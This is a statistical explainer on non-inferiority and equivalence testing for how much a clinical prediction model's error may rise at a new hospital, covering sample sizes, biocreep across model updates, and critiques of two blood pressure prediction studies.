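z = (m − observed rise) / SE

If z is above 1.96, the test rejects the null hypothesis at the one-sided 2.5% level. Suppose the RMSE rises by 0.5 mmHg with a standard error of 0.15, and the margin is 1 mmHg. Then z is 3.3 and the p-value is 0.0004, which is strong evidence that the true rise is below 1 mmHg. The ordinary test against zero also gives a z of 3.3, so the model is worse at the new hospital, but by a tolerable amount.

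*Suitability Filter* (2025) applies this kind of test to a classifier. It uses a one-sided t-test for separate samples to compare the classifier's estimated accuracy on new data and on the original test data. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version for comparing two models on the same dataset.

An equivalence test also rules out a large change in the other direction. It has two null hypotheses, Δ ≥ m and Δ ≤ −m, and researchers can claim equivalence only if they reject both. A non-inferiority test is usually the better choice for assessing degradation, because a hospital has no reason to turn down a model for making smaller errors than expected. A large improvement still deserves an explanation, since the new patients may just be easier to predict.

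### Reading the result from a confidence interval

The condition z > 1.96 means that the observed rise plus 1.96 standard errors is less than m. A model therefore passes the non-inferiority test when the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is below the margin. *Null regions* extends this to other tests by treating a result as significant if the whole interval lies outside the values covered by the null hypothesis. A test of whether the rise exceeds the margin has the null hypothesis Δ ≤ m, so the whole interval must be above m for the result to be significant.

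Here are some invented results for a margin of 1 mmHg:

| Result | 95% interval for the rise in RMSE (mmHg) | Different from zero? | Conclusion about the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly within the margin | −0.4 to 0.6 | Not shown | The rise is tolerable |
| Statistically worse yet within the margin | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes, worse | The rise is real but tolerable |
| Inconclusive | −0.5 to 2.1 | Not shown | The rise could be tolerable or not |
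| Statistically worse but inconclusive | 0.3 to 1.9 | Yes, worse | The rise is real but could be tolerable or not |
| Clearly beyond the margin | 1.4 to 3.0 | Yes, worse | The rise is too large |
| Improved | −1.9 to −0.3 | Yes, better | Non-inferior, but not shown to be equivalent |

Of the intervals −0.4 to 0.6 and −0.5 to 2.1, only the narrower one shows that the model is good enough. P-values against zero would miss this difference, because neither result is significant. When an interval includes zero but is inconclusive, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares machine-learning methods, reports "no difference detected" and never equivalence.

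The confidence level can change the conclusion. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* explains that an equivalence test with each one-sided test at the 5% level corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. Suppose the observed rise is 0.1 mmHg with a standard error of 0.5. The 90% interval, −0.7 to 0.9, lies within 1 mmHg of zero, but the 95% interval, −0.9 to 1.1, does not. Researchers should choose the level before they see the data.

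### The probability that the rise exceeds the margin

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the rise is larger than the margin, which may be what a hospital most wants to know. It combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rise was beforehand. If the prior treats all rises as equally plausible and the estimate is roughly normal, the probability is:

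P(Δ > m) = 1 − Φ((m − observed rise) / SE)

For the interval from −0.5 to 2.1 mmHg, the observed rise is 0.8 and the standard error is 0.66, so the probability that the true rise exceeds 1 mmHg is 38%. For the interval from 0.3 to 1.9, the probability is 60%. Both results are inconclusive, but a hospital might reasonably keep using the model in the first case while it collects more data, and suspend it in the second. With this prior, the model passes the non-inferiority test exactly when the probability is below 2.5%.

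The prior can include evidence from earlier validations. Suppose similar models typically had a rise of 0.5 mmHg at new hospitals, with an SD of 0.5. Combining this with the interval from −0.5 to 2.1 lowers the probability from 38% to 16%. If the typical rise was 1.5 mmHg instead, the probability would be 73%. With so little data, the probability depends largely on the prior, so a report should show the results for several priors.

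Researchers disagree about how much Bayesian methods gain over a pair of one-sided tests. In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues write that one Bayesian method in their comparison had more power to detect equivalence but also a higher rate of false claims. Campbell and Gustafson replied that the methods perform alike when they are set to the same error rate. If so, the main advantage of the Bayesian version is that its result is easier to understand.

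### How many patients the test needs

When both RMSEs are close to 10 mmHg and each hospital contributes n independent patients, the difference has a standard error of about 10/√n (from the formula for the standard error of a single RMSE). The number of patients needed for a 95% interval of ±w is therefore:

n ≈ (1.96 × RMSE / w)²

For an interval of ±1 mmHg, this is (1.96 × 10)², or about 384 patients at each hospital. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many patients.

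An interval of ±1 mmHg is still too wide for a reliable test against a margin of 1 mmHg. The upper limit is below the margin only if the observed rise is below zero, which happens just half the time when the model is equally good at both hospitals. The table shows the chance of passing for larger samples:

| Patients per hospital | Chance of passing if the true rise is 0 | Chance of passing if the true rise is 0.5 mmHg |
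|---|---|---|
| 384 | 50% | 16% |
| 785 | 80% | 29% |
| 1,051 | 90% | 37% |
| 3,140 | Over 99% | 80% |

A model whose error truly rises by 0.5 mmHg is within the margin, but a study with 384 patients per hospital would usually fail to show this. These sample sizes also assume normally distributed errors and one reading per patient. Outliers or repeated readings would require more patients.

The size of the original test sample matters as much as that of the new one, so developers who report an RMSE from a small test set make later degradation hard to measure. If the original RMSE came from only 200 patients, an interval of ±1 mmHg would need about 4,850 patients at the new hospital. If it came from fewer than about 192, no number of new patients would be enough, because the uncertainty in the original RMSE alone would make the interval too wide.

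### Published sample sizes for validation

Published methods for continuous outcomes are designed to estimate performance precisely at the new hospital rather than to compare hospitals. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* gives four sample size calculations and recommends using the largest result. The table applies them to a blood pressure model with an expected RMSE of 10 mmHg in patients whose outcome SD is 20 mmHg, so R-squared is 0.75. It assumes the model is well calibrated.

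| Measure | Formula for the number of patients | Target | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 4R²(1 − R²)² / SE² | 95% interval 0.1 wide | 289 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | outcome variance × (1 − R²) / SE² | 95% interval 5 mmHg wide | 62 |
| Calibration slope | (1 − R²) / (SE² × R²) + 1 | 95% interval 0.3 wide | 58 |
| Residual variance | Fixed minimum | Margin of error of 10% | 235 |

In each formula, SE is the target interval width divided by 3.92. The largest result is 289 patients. For the back pain model described earlier, the four results were 886, 184, 258 and 235.

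The minimum of 235 patients is the closest thing to a sample-size rule for RMSE. With normal errors, 235 patients give a 95% interval of about ±9% for the SD of error but ±18% for the variance, so the 10% seems to refer to the SD. For an RMSE of 10 mmHg, ±9% is ±0.9 mmHg, which is nearly the whole 1 mmHg margin before allowing for uncertainty at the original hospital. A validation can therefore meet all four targets and still be too small to test that margin.

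A large sample from one hospital also can't show how a model would perform elsewhere. In *Application and development of statistical methods for prediction modelling in healthcare research*, Archer (2025) tested a birthweight model on several groups of patients, each larger than the recommended minimum. After she allowed for differences in performance between the groups, the intervals for average performance were wider than those from any single group.

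### Acceptable degradation when building a model

Developers can also plan for an acceptable loss before they build a model. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, use "degradation" for a different comparison, between a fitted model and the one its developers would have obtained from unlimited data, both tested in the same population. Their method simulates the whole process:

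1. Specify a reference model that stands in for the truth, using earlier research.
2. Use it to generate a very large population with known risks.
3. Draw a development sample of the planned size, build a model on it, and measure how far it falls short of the reference model in the population.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times to see how the loss varies.

The developers then choose a sample size that makes an acceptable loss likely. For example, they might aim for a 90% chance that the c statistic falls by less than 0.025. Riley and colleagues call this chance an assurance probability. It is more informative than the average loss because a developer usually has only one dataset, and a model built from that dataset may lose more than the average.

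Their example uses models that predict complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. The reference model has a c statistic of 0.76. Other models were built with the lasso, a form of logistic regression that shrinks weak predictors towards zero. When built on 75 women, these models had an average calibration slope of 0.95, close to the ideal of 1. But individual slopes mostly ranged from 0 to 3.18, so many of the models were badly calibrated. With 456 women, the range narrowed to between 0.76 and 1.33.

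The required sample size also depends on the modelling method. With a Bayesian version of ridge regression, another shrinkage method, the chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 was 20% with 75 women and 70% with 456. A 90% chance required about 1,000 women. With gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, the chance was zero even with 456 women.

The method depends on the reference model, and Riley and colleagues call for more research on how sensitive the results are to that choice. They developed the method for yes-or-no outcomes. For a model that predicts blood pressure, it could be adapted to require, for example, a 90% assurance probability that the model's RMSE is within 0.5 mmHg of the reference model's.

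### Uncertainty in the model and in the validation

A confidence interval from external validation normally treats the model as fixed. But if the developers had drawn a different sample of patients, they would have built a slightly different model with a different performance. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, divide the uncertainty in a performance estimate into a part due to the model and a part due to the validation sample:

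total variance = model variance + validation variance

They draw thousands of plausible sets of coefficients for the model and measure the performance of each on the same validation patients. The variance of those results is the model variance. The validation variance is the average of the usual sampling variances. For example, if the model and validation standard errors are 0.3 and 0.4 mmHg, the variances are 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.25. The total standard error is then 0.5 mmHg, and the model variance is 36% of the total variance.

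They tested this on data from a trial of heart attack treatments, building a model of death within 30 days on 1,231 patients from one region and validating it on 1,717 from another:

| Measure | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | Interval with model uncertainty | Share due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
| c statistic | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 36% |
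| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |

The Brier score is a mean squared error, so the model's share might also be small for RMSE, but one example is not enough to conclude that it is.

Which interval to use depends on the decision. A hospital that will install the model as it stands should use the usual interval, because other models that the developers might have built don't affect its patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue that the wider interval matters to a committee writing a national guideline, which wants to avoid reversing its advice when the developers rebuild the model. The shares also show that more validation patients would do little to narrow the interval for the calibration slope here, while a larger development sample would narrow it a lot.

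### Margins chosen too late or set too wide

If researchers choose the margin after seeing the data, the test no longer protects against a wrong conclusion. A team that finds an interval from −0.1 to 1.3 mmHg can call 1.5 mmHg the largest tolerable rise and pass the test. It could do the same with any interval, so passing would provide no evidence about the model. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, also point out that it is difficult to choose a good margin in advance, because one that is too small leaves the test with little power and one that is too large makes a claim of equivalence meaningless.

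A margin can be too wide for a particular model even if researchers chose it early and for good clinical reasons. As shown earlier, a weak model can lose all its predictive value before its RMSE rises by 5 mmHg. Drug regulators address a similar problem by requiring trials to use the narrower of two margins, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. One margin preserves part of the standard treatment's effect, typically at least half, and the other is one that doctors would accept on clinical grounds.

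For a prediction model, the corresponding effect is its advantage over predicting the average for everyone, measured as the outcome SD minus the RMSE. With an outcome SD of 17 mmHg and an RMSE of 12 mmHg, the advantage is 5 mmHg. Half of that is 2.5 mmHg, so a clinical margin of 2 mmHg would be acceptable. If the RMSE is 15.2 mmHg, the advantage is 1.8 mmHg and the margin should be no more than 0.9 mmHg.

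The pre-eclampsia example has the same problem with net benefit. Riley and colleagues say that 75 women might be enough for someone who wants a model to keep at least 80% of the reference model's net benefit. But treating every woman as high-risk, without using a model, would keep 88% of that net benefit.

Poor measurements can also make a rise in error look smaller than it is. *Through the looking glass* warns that a non-inferiority trial may succeed only because it couldn't tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Suppose a model's RMSE against patients' actual blood pressure rises from 5 to 6.5 mmHg, which exceeds a margin of 1 mmHg. If both hospitals use a reference measurement with a random error of 8 mmHg, the observed RMSEs are 9.4 and 10.3 mmHg, and the rise seems to be only 0.9 mmHg, which is within the margin. Testing more patients would make this estimate more precise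 but wouldn't correct it.

### Small changes that exceed an acceptance limit

A model can pass a test against a margin even when a small rise in its error takes it over its acceptance limit. Suppose a hospital's acceptance limit is an RMSE of 10 mmHg and its margin for a rise is 1 mmHg. With 4,400 patients at each hospital, the RMSE rises from 9.8 to 10.4. The 95% interval for the rise is 0.3 to 0.9 mmHg, so the model passes the non-inferiority test. The interval for the new RMSE is 10.2 to 10.6, so the model is clearly over the limit.

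The remedy is to require the model to pass two tests. The upper limit of the interval for the rise must be below the margin, and the upper limit of the interval for the new RMSE must be below the acceptance limit. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because a model that truly fails either requirement has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 2.5% chance of passing both.

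### Small losses over successive updates

Developers often retrain a model on newer data or simplify it to use fewer inputs. If they compare each version only with the one before it, small losses in performance can add up. Drug researchers call the equivalent problem in clinical trials biocreep. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next trial, so that effectiveness declines over time.

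Suppose a model has an RMSE of 10 mmHg and each update raises it by 0.6 mmHg. Every update is within a margin of 1 mmHg of the previous version, but after five updates the RMSE is 13 mmHg. Comparing each version with the original model would reveal the problem at the second update, when the total rise reaches 1.2 mmHg. An acceptance limit of 12 mmHg would reveal it at the fourth, when the RMSE reaches 12.4 mmHg.

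Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, using a model that classifies patients as having a disease or not. They measured its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom it clears), with a margin of 5 percentage points for each. To gain approval, an update had to be non-inferior on both measures and better on at least one. In one simulation, the developer proposed 200 updates, each 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse.

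In another, the updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved version:

| Approval rule | Steadily worsening updates | Updates that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
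| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed bio-creep when updates steadily worsened. Comparing only with the first version prevented this but worked badly in the other simulation, because the first version was poor and almost any update could match it. The model could therefore lose most of what it had gained. Only the comparison with every approved version did well both times. (This rule also limited the number of wrong approvals across repeated tests.)

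The stricter rule delays good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who made large improvements each time, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under this rule and 79.0% if every update was approved. The rule also depends on patients staying much the same. When the relative performance of versions changed over time, bad updates passed the rule, and the final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for keeping the first version.

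Regulators' rules differ on this. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with a device, and updates that meet the plan's criteria then need no new submission. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), developers must define those criteria in advance, and FDA guidance recommends against releasing an update that fails them. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that in China, an update that uses new training data counts as a major change if its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Comparing with the registered version helps prevent bio-creep, but a rule that relies on statistical significance has no margin. In the earlier examples, a rise of 0.2 mmHg in 50,000 independent readings would count as major, while a rise of 2 mmHg in 60 patients would count as minor.

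### Fixing the margin and the acceptance limit in advance

Before testing a model at a new hospital, researchers should write down a margin and an acceptance limit, with a reason for each. They should also choose the error measure, the confidence level, the number of patients and the version of the model to compare against. For a blood pressure model with an RMSE of 9 mmHg at its original hospital, the plan might set a margin of 1 mmHg for the rise in RMSE and an acceptance limit of 10.5 mmHg for the new RMSE, both judged by the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Separate limits on mean error would detect a new bias that RMSE doesn't show.

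The plan should also specify what the hospital will do if the result is inconclusive. It might collect more data while doctors continue to measure blood pressure in the usual way. If the plan leaves this out, people who like the model will tend to treat an inconclusive result as a pass.

The main objection to testing against a margin is that researchers often have no good way to choose one. Even in drug trials, where regulators have required a margin for decades, many choices are poorly explained. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a justification for the margin in 62 of 114 trials. Another 24 gave none despite having detailed enough documents to include one, and the rest had too little documentation to tell. The most common justification was that the difference was clinically unimportant, usually in clinicians' judgement. Researchers testing prediction models have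 even less guidance, because most published thresholds limit the level of error rather than how much it can rise.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, recommend that researchers stop testing against a fixed margin and instead report the smallest margin that the data support, which is the upper confidence limit for the difference. For the interval from −0.5 to 2.1 mmHg, researchers would report that the rise is below 2.1 mmHg with 97.5% confidence. A hospital could then work out how many wrong treatment decisions a rise of 2.1 mmHg would cause and use that number as a cautious upper estimate.

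Critics answer that such a margin can't confirm anything, because the data always pass a test against a limit calculated from those same data. Koobs and Koning reply that what matters is how useful the number is for later decisions. They also warn that the confidence level must not depend on the data, except with a method they developed for this purpose.

Their proposal is a good way to report results, since readers with different margins can all use the same upper limit. But a team must still decide what rise is tolerable, and if it decides after seeing the limit, it can easily persuade itself that 2.1 mmHg is small. A hospital with no good clinical argument for a margin can at least set it at half of the model's advantage over predicting the average.

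## Two blood pressure studies judged by each method

Azam and Singh's intensive care study has two versions with very different results, and the model passes in both if the margin for the rise in systolic RMSE is 5 mmHg. A larger study of models that use an optical sensor has some of the same problems. Neither study reports the numbers called "implied" or "estimated" below, which are calculated from the published figures. The estimated intervals assume roughly normal errors and count each patient as one independent result.

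### The July 2025 version

Azam and Singh built their model on patients from MIMIC-III, an intensive care database from one hospital, and tested it on patients from eICU, which covers many hospitals. These are the results in the July 2025 version, with the outcome SDs they imply:

| | MIMIC-III (889 patients) | eICU (378 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic RMSE (mmHg) | 6.03 | 7.84 |
| Systolic R-squared | 0.86 | 0.845 |
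| Implied systolic SD (mmHg) | 16.1 | 19.9 |
| Diastolic RMSE (mmHg) | 7.13 | 9.31 |
| Diastolic R-squared | 0.49 | 0.319 |
| Implied diastolic SD (mmHg) | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| BHS grade for both pressures | B | C |

The systolic RMSE rose by 30%, while R-squared fell by less than 2%. Judging by the implied SDs, systolic pressure varied more among the eICU patients, so the larger errors made up about the same share of the variance. If the SD had stayed at 16.1 mmHg, an RMSE of 7.84 would have given an R-squared of about 0.76. The stable R-squared is therefore weak evidence that the model works equally well in both places.

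Azam and Singh report a p-value below 0.001 for the degradation, which is consistent with the sample sizes. The estimated 95% interval is 1.2 to 2.4 mmHg for the 1.81 mmHg rise in systolic error and 1.4 to 2.9 mmHg for the 2.18 mmHg rise in diastolic error. Both intervals are well below Azam and Singh's clinical threshold of 5 mmHg, so the model would pass a non-inferiority test with that margin but fail one with a margin of 1 mmHg.

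The 5 mmHg margin was almost impossible to exceed for diastolic pressure. A model with no predictive value, which predicted the eICU average for everyone, would have had an RMSE of about 11.3 mmHg. That is only 4.2 mmHg above the original 7.13, so it would still have passed.

The rise in diastolic error also almost certainly makes the model fail the AAMI criterion, which allows a mean error of up to 5 mmHg in either direction and an SD of up to 8 mmHg. In MIMIC-III, the reported limits of agreement (the mean error plus or minus 1.96 SDs) imply a mean error near zero and an SD of 7.1 mmHg, which meets the criterion. Azam and Singh don't give the mean error in eICU, but the squared RMSE there is 86.7. This is the sum of the squared mean error and the squared SD, so the SD can be 8 mmHg or less only if the mean error is at least 4.8 mmHg in either direction. The model can therefore pass only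 if its mean error is between 4.8 and 5.0 mmHg in either direction.

The systolic RMSE of 7.84 mmHg probably still meets the AAMI criterion, but not the stricter per-person rule, which requires 85% of patients to have an error of 10 mmHg or less. This roughly corresponds to an RMSE limit of 6.9 mmHg. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, the share of patients within 10 mmHg falls from an estimated 90% in MIMIC-III to 80% in eICU.

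Azam and Singh's other clinical threshold was a fall to BHS grade D, and the model fell only from B to C. This threshold is much stricter than the 5 mmHg margin. With unbiased normal errors, grade D begins at an RMSE of about 9.5 mmHg, above which fewer than 40% of predictions are within 5 mmHg of the true value. The diastolic model would reach grade D after a 2.4 mmHg rise in RMSE. The actual rise was 2.18 mmHg, which is less than half the 5 mmHg margin but only about 0.2 mmHg short of grade D.

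### Eight patients with low blood pressure

Azam and Singh also report the share of systolic predictions within 5 mmHg by blood pressure category. It was zero for the eight patients with low blood pressure, 57% for patients with normal blood pressure, 56% for those with prehypertension, 63% for those with stage 1 hypertension, and 70% for those with stage 2.

This result is hard to attribute to chance, even though eight patients are usually too few to support a conclusion. If the true share were 56%, the probability of eight misses in a row would be about 0.1%. But with so few patients, the true share could be anywhere from zero to an estimated 37%.

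These eight patients barely affect the overall RMSE. If the model had been wrong by 20 mmHg for each of them, the RMSE for the other 881 patients would be about 5.75 mmHg, compared with 6.03 overall.

The group sizes in this breakdown add up to 889, so the eight patients came from MIMIC-III, although Azam and Singh present the failure as a finding from external validation. The model already predicted poorly for these patients at the original hospital, and a margin for degradation can't detect a fault that already existed there. How well the model predicts low blood pressure in eICU remains unknown. Azam and Singh suggest manual verification for patients with low pressure, but a doctor who relied on the model wouldn't know which patients those were.

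### A blood pressure category among the inputs

Data leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information about the outcome that wouldn't be available in real use. The model then performs better in tests than in practice, often by a lot.

Azam and Singh filtered their inputs to prevent leakage, but "sbp_category" (systolic blood pressure category) remained. They measured each input's influence with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. The category had an average influence of about 16 on systolic predictions, followed by an indicator for prehypertension at about 4 and the SD of the patient's systolic readings at about 1.5. All three inputs require measuring the patient's blood pressure, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

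Predicting systolic pressure from a patient's blood pressure category alone could produce results close to the published ones. If systolic pressure is normally distributed with a mean of 120 mmHg and an SD of 16, and the categories are divided at 90, 120, 140 and 160 mmHg, predicting the category average for each patient would give an estimated R-squared of 0.83 and an RMSE of 6.6 mmHg. The model, which also used other inputs, achieved an R-squared of 0.86 and an RMSE of 6.03 mmHg.

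Leakage would also help explain why systolic R-squared held up so well in eICU. The link between heart rate and blood pressure may differ between hospitals, but a patient in the 120 to 140 category has a pressure in that range at any hospital. External validation is a poor test for this kind of leakage because the leaked category still predicts blood pressure at the new hospital.

Two arguments support a more innocent explanation. Azam and Singh call the input a "baseline" category in one table, so it might come from an earlier reading. That would be legitimate, but the model should then have to predict better than simply repeating that reading. Azam and Singh also found that removing the baseline category raised the systolic RMSE by only 4.1%, which seems too little for such an influential input. But the model still had other inputs based on blood pressure, which may have supplied much of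 the same information.

The revised version makes leakage the more likely explanation. Azam and Singh removed every input whose name contained "sbp", "dbp", "map", "blood_pressure" or "category", and checked that no remaining input correlated above 0.65 with either pressure. The category in the invented example would have a correlation of about 0.9. In MIMIC-III, the systolic R-squared fell from 0.86 to 0.248, and the RMSE rose from 6.03 to 14.84 mmHg. The patients and the set of inputs had also changed, so leakage may not account for the whole difference.

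Some leakage may remain. The revised model estimates a patient's average blood pressure over the whole intensive care stay from the average heart rate and laboratory results over the same stay. Azam and Singh's list of clinical features also includes whether the patient died. A hospital has this information only after the stay ends, so the results don't show how well the model would predict blood pressure in advance.

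### The revised version

The revised study used 7,167 patients from MIMIC-III and 1,060 from eICU. Azam and Singh tested a baseline model with 22 inputs, two versions with some of the inputs removed, and a model limited to 16 inputs available in both databases. The last column of the table shows the implied spread of systolic pressure in the eICU test patients:

| Model | RMSE, MIMIC-III and eICU (mmHg) | R-squared, MIMIC-III and eICU | Implied SD in eICU (mmHg) |
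|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 22 inputs | 14.84 and 18.69 | 0.248 and −0.024 | 18.5 |
| Without drugs, 17 inputs | 15.22 and 19.16 | 0.210 and −0.076 | 18.5 |
| Without laboratory results, 16 inputs | 15.50 and 18.92 | 0.180 and −0.049 | 18.5 |
| Inputs available in both, 16 inputs | 15.27 and 17.32 | 0.214 and −0.115 | 16.4 |

In eICU, the baseline model did slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone, even though its RMSE had risen by only 3.85 mmHg. The estimated 95% interval for the rise is 3.0 to 4.7 mmHg, so the model would pass a non-inferiority test with a 5 mmHg margin despite having no useful predictive value. The large sample adds to the problem by narrowing the interval enough to keep its upper limit below the margin.

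The margin fails here because the model was weak to begin with. The implied outcome SD in MIMIC-III is 17.1 mmHg, only about 2.3 above the model's RMSE. If the SD had been the same in eICU, losing all predictive value would have added only about 2.3 mmHg to the RMSE. The wider spread of pressures in eICU accounts for about another 1.4 mmHg of the rise, and the remaining 0.2 comes from the model doing worse than predicting the average pressure for every patient. A margin set at half the model's original advantage over predicting the average would have been about 1.1 mmHg, which the rise clearly exceeds.

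Percentage changes are no better. Azam and Singh report that RMSE rose 26% for this model, compared with 30% for systolic pressure in the July version. By that measure, the model that had become useless degraded less than the one that still had an R-squared of 0.845. They also report a 110% fall in R-squared.

The model would have failed an acceptance limit before anyone tested it in eICU. Its RMSE in MIMIC-III was already 14.84 mmHg, and a model with an RMSE above 9.4 mmHg can't meet the AAMI criterion.

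### A smaller error with a worse R-squared

Azam and Singh regard the result from the model with 16 shared inputs as the strongest evidence that relationships between inputs and blood pressure don't carry over between hospitals. For the baseline model, they had to fill in six inputs missing from eICU with typical values from MIMIC-III, which might have caused the failure. The 16-input model didn't need this, but its R-squared was worse, at −0.115 compared with −0.024.

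The 16-input model's RMSE, however, was better, at 17.32 mmHg compared with 18.69. If both models had been tested on the same patients, the one with the lower RMSE would also have had the higher R-squared. The SD of the outcome implied by each model's RMSE and R-squared also suggests that the test patients differed. It is 16.4 mmHg for the 16-input model, but 18.5 mmHg for the other three models in the table and for two more versions of the baseline that filled in missing values differently. Azam and Singh trained the 16-input model only on patients with complete data and may have tested it only on such patients too, although they give 1,060 as the number of eICU patients for every model.

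The 16-input model still failed, since its R-squared was well below zero. But the two R-squared values can't show that removing the filled-in inputs made performance worse. To find out, Azam and Singh would have to test both models on the same patients.

The results of the other two models don't identify a single group of inputs as the cause, either. In the July version, drugs seemed a likely cause because their distribution differed most between the databases, but removing them lowered the R-squared in eICU from −0.024 to −0.076. Removing the laboratory results instead lowered it to −0.049. Azam and Singh call −0.049 the best external performance, but the baseline model's −0.024 was better.

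### Recalibration and reweighting

Azam and Singh then tried to correct the 16-input model with a straight-line recalibration, which raised its systolic R-squared in eICU from −0.170 to 0.024. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, raised it to 0.016. The starting value differs from the −0.115 they report for the same model elsewhere, so something about the test must have changed again. They list the straight-line improvement as 19.4% in a column for changes in RMSE, but 19.4 is the percentage-point gain in R-squared. Based on the R-squared values, RMSE fell by about 9%.

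Most of the loss therefore doesn't look like a simple error of level or scale. If they fitted the line to the eICU test patients, an R-squared of 0.024 would mean a correlation of only about 0.15 between predictions and true values, and no straight-line correction could do better. But according to their methods section, they fitted it to MIMIC-III patients. A line fitted to those patients can't account for pressures in eICU being higher or lower than the model predicts, so a local correction might work better than these results suggest.

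Azam and Singh also retrained the model with extra weight on MIMIC-III patients who resembled those in eICU. This brought no improvement (R-squared was −0.141), so differences in the measured inputs are probably not the whole explanation. They also blame differences in patients and measurement protocols, which is plausible, but their experiments don't separate the two.

### Blood pressure from an optical sensor

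Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, trained five neural networks to estimate blood pressure from an optical pulse signal alone. They used PulseDB, a collection of ten-second recordings from intensive care patients (in MIMIC-III) and surgical patients (in a database called VitalDB). They split the recordings in three ways:

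- In the calibrated split, the same patients appear in training and testing, with different recordings.
- In the calibration-free split, all the test patients are new to the model.
- In the AAMI split, the test patients are also new, and more of them have very high or low blood pressure.

Their main measure was MAE. The table shows systolic and diastolic results for the network they chose for further tests, trained and tested on both kinds of patients:

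| Split | Network's MAE (mmHg) | MAE of predicting the median for everyone (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 9.43 and 5.98 | 16.66 and 9.85 |
| Calibration-free | 13.97 and 8.51 | 16.48 and 9.75 |
| AAMI | 19.38 and 14.04 | 25.48 and 17.29 |

The calibrated result looks much better because the network can learn each patient's usual pressure and recognise the patient's signal. This is legitimate if the device will be calibrated to each patient, but it is leakage if the developers present the result as the error for new patients. The network trained on the calibrated split had a systolic MAE of 15.53 mmHg on the calibration-free test patients, 6.1 mmHg more than on patients in its training data, even though both groups came from PulseDB.

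Other researchers have made this mistake. *Blood pressure estimation from photoplethysmography by considering* argues that impressive earlier results were too optimistic because of how researchers split their training and test data. González, Hsieh and Chen (2023), in *A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram*, prepared four public datasets with a validation procedure designed to prevent leakage between training and test data. Moulaeifard and colleagues used these four datasets for external validation.

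### Errors on four external datasets

The table gives systolic MAE in mmHg for two networks trained on the calibration-free split, one using data from intensive care and surgical patients and the other using data from surgical patients only. On new patients from the same sources as their training data, their errors were 13.97 and 12.70 mmHg. The last column gives the errors of two networks that González and colleagues trained on each dataset itself.

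| Dataset | Predicting the dataset's average (estimated) | Trained on both | Trained on surgery | Trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors: 1,195 intensive care patients | 17.4 | 21.15 | 18.45 | 17.46 and 17.29 |
| UCI: 10,793 intensive care patients | Unclear | 24.73 | 25.05 | 16.59 and 21.92 |
| PPGBP: 218 people with cardiovascular conditions | 16.4 | 25.03 | 18.69 | 13.62 and 11.01 |
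| BCG: 40 mostly healthy people | 12.2 | 14.99 | 10.05 | 12.20 and 9.89 |

The estimates in the second column are 0.8 times the outcome SD, which is the MAE of always predicting the average when pressures are normally distributed. UCI has no estimate because its listed SD of 11.16 mmHg looks wrong. With that SD, always predicting the average would give an MAE of about 9 mmHg, but even the better of the two networks trained on UCI had an error of 16.59 mmHg.

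The external error reported in the abstract depends on the choice of model. Moulaeifard and colleagues originally reported external systolic errors of 15.0 to 25.1 mmHg, which match the network trained on both groups. The current abstract gives 10.0 to 18.6 mmHg. This range seems to combine results from better models and leave out UCI, where every systolic error was at least 19.70 mmHg. Picking the best model for each dataset after seeing the results also makes external performance look better than a hospital should expect.

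### The same checks on the optical models

The network trained on both groups did worse than predicting the local average on all three datasets where this comparison is possible. The one trained on surgical patients did worse on Sensors and PPGBP but better on BCG. It had still learned something useful, since its MAE on Sensors was 18.45 mmHg, compared with an estimated 23.4 mmHg from predicting the surgical patients' average, 115.6 mmHg, for everyone. But a hospital that knew its own patients' average could do slightly better without any sensor.

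Like Azam and Singh's revised model, these networks were weak to begin with. On PulseDB, the error of the network trained on both groups was only 2.5 mmHg lower than the error from always predicting the median. If the network's errors and the patients' pressures are both roughly normally distributed, this implies an R-squared of about 0.28, close to the 0.248 of the revised intensive care model. Losing all predictive ability would have added about 2.5 mmHg to the network's error if the spread of pressures had stayed the same.

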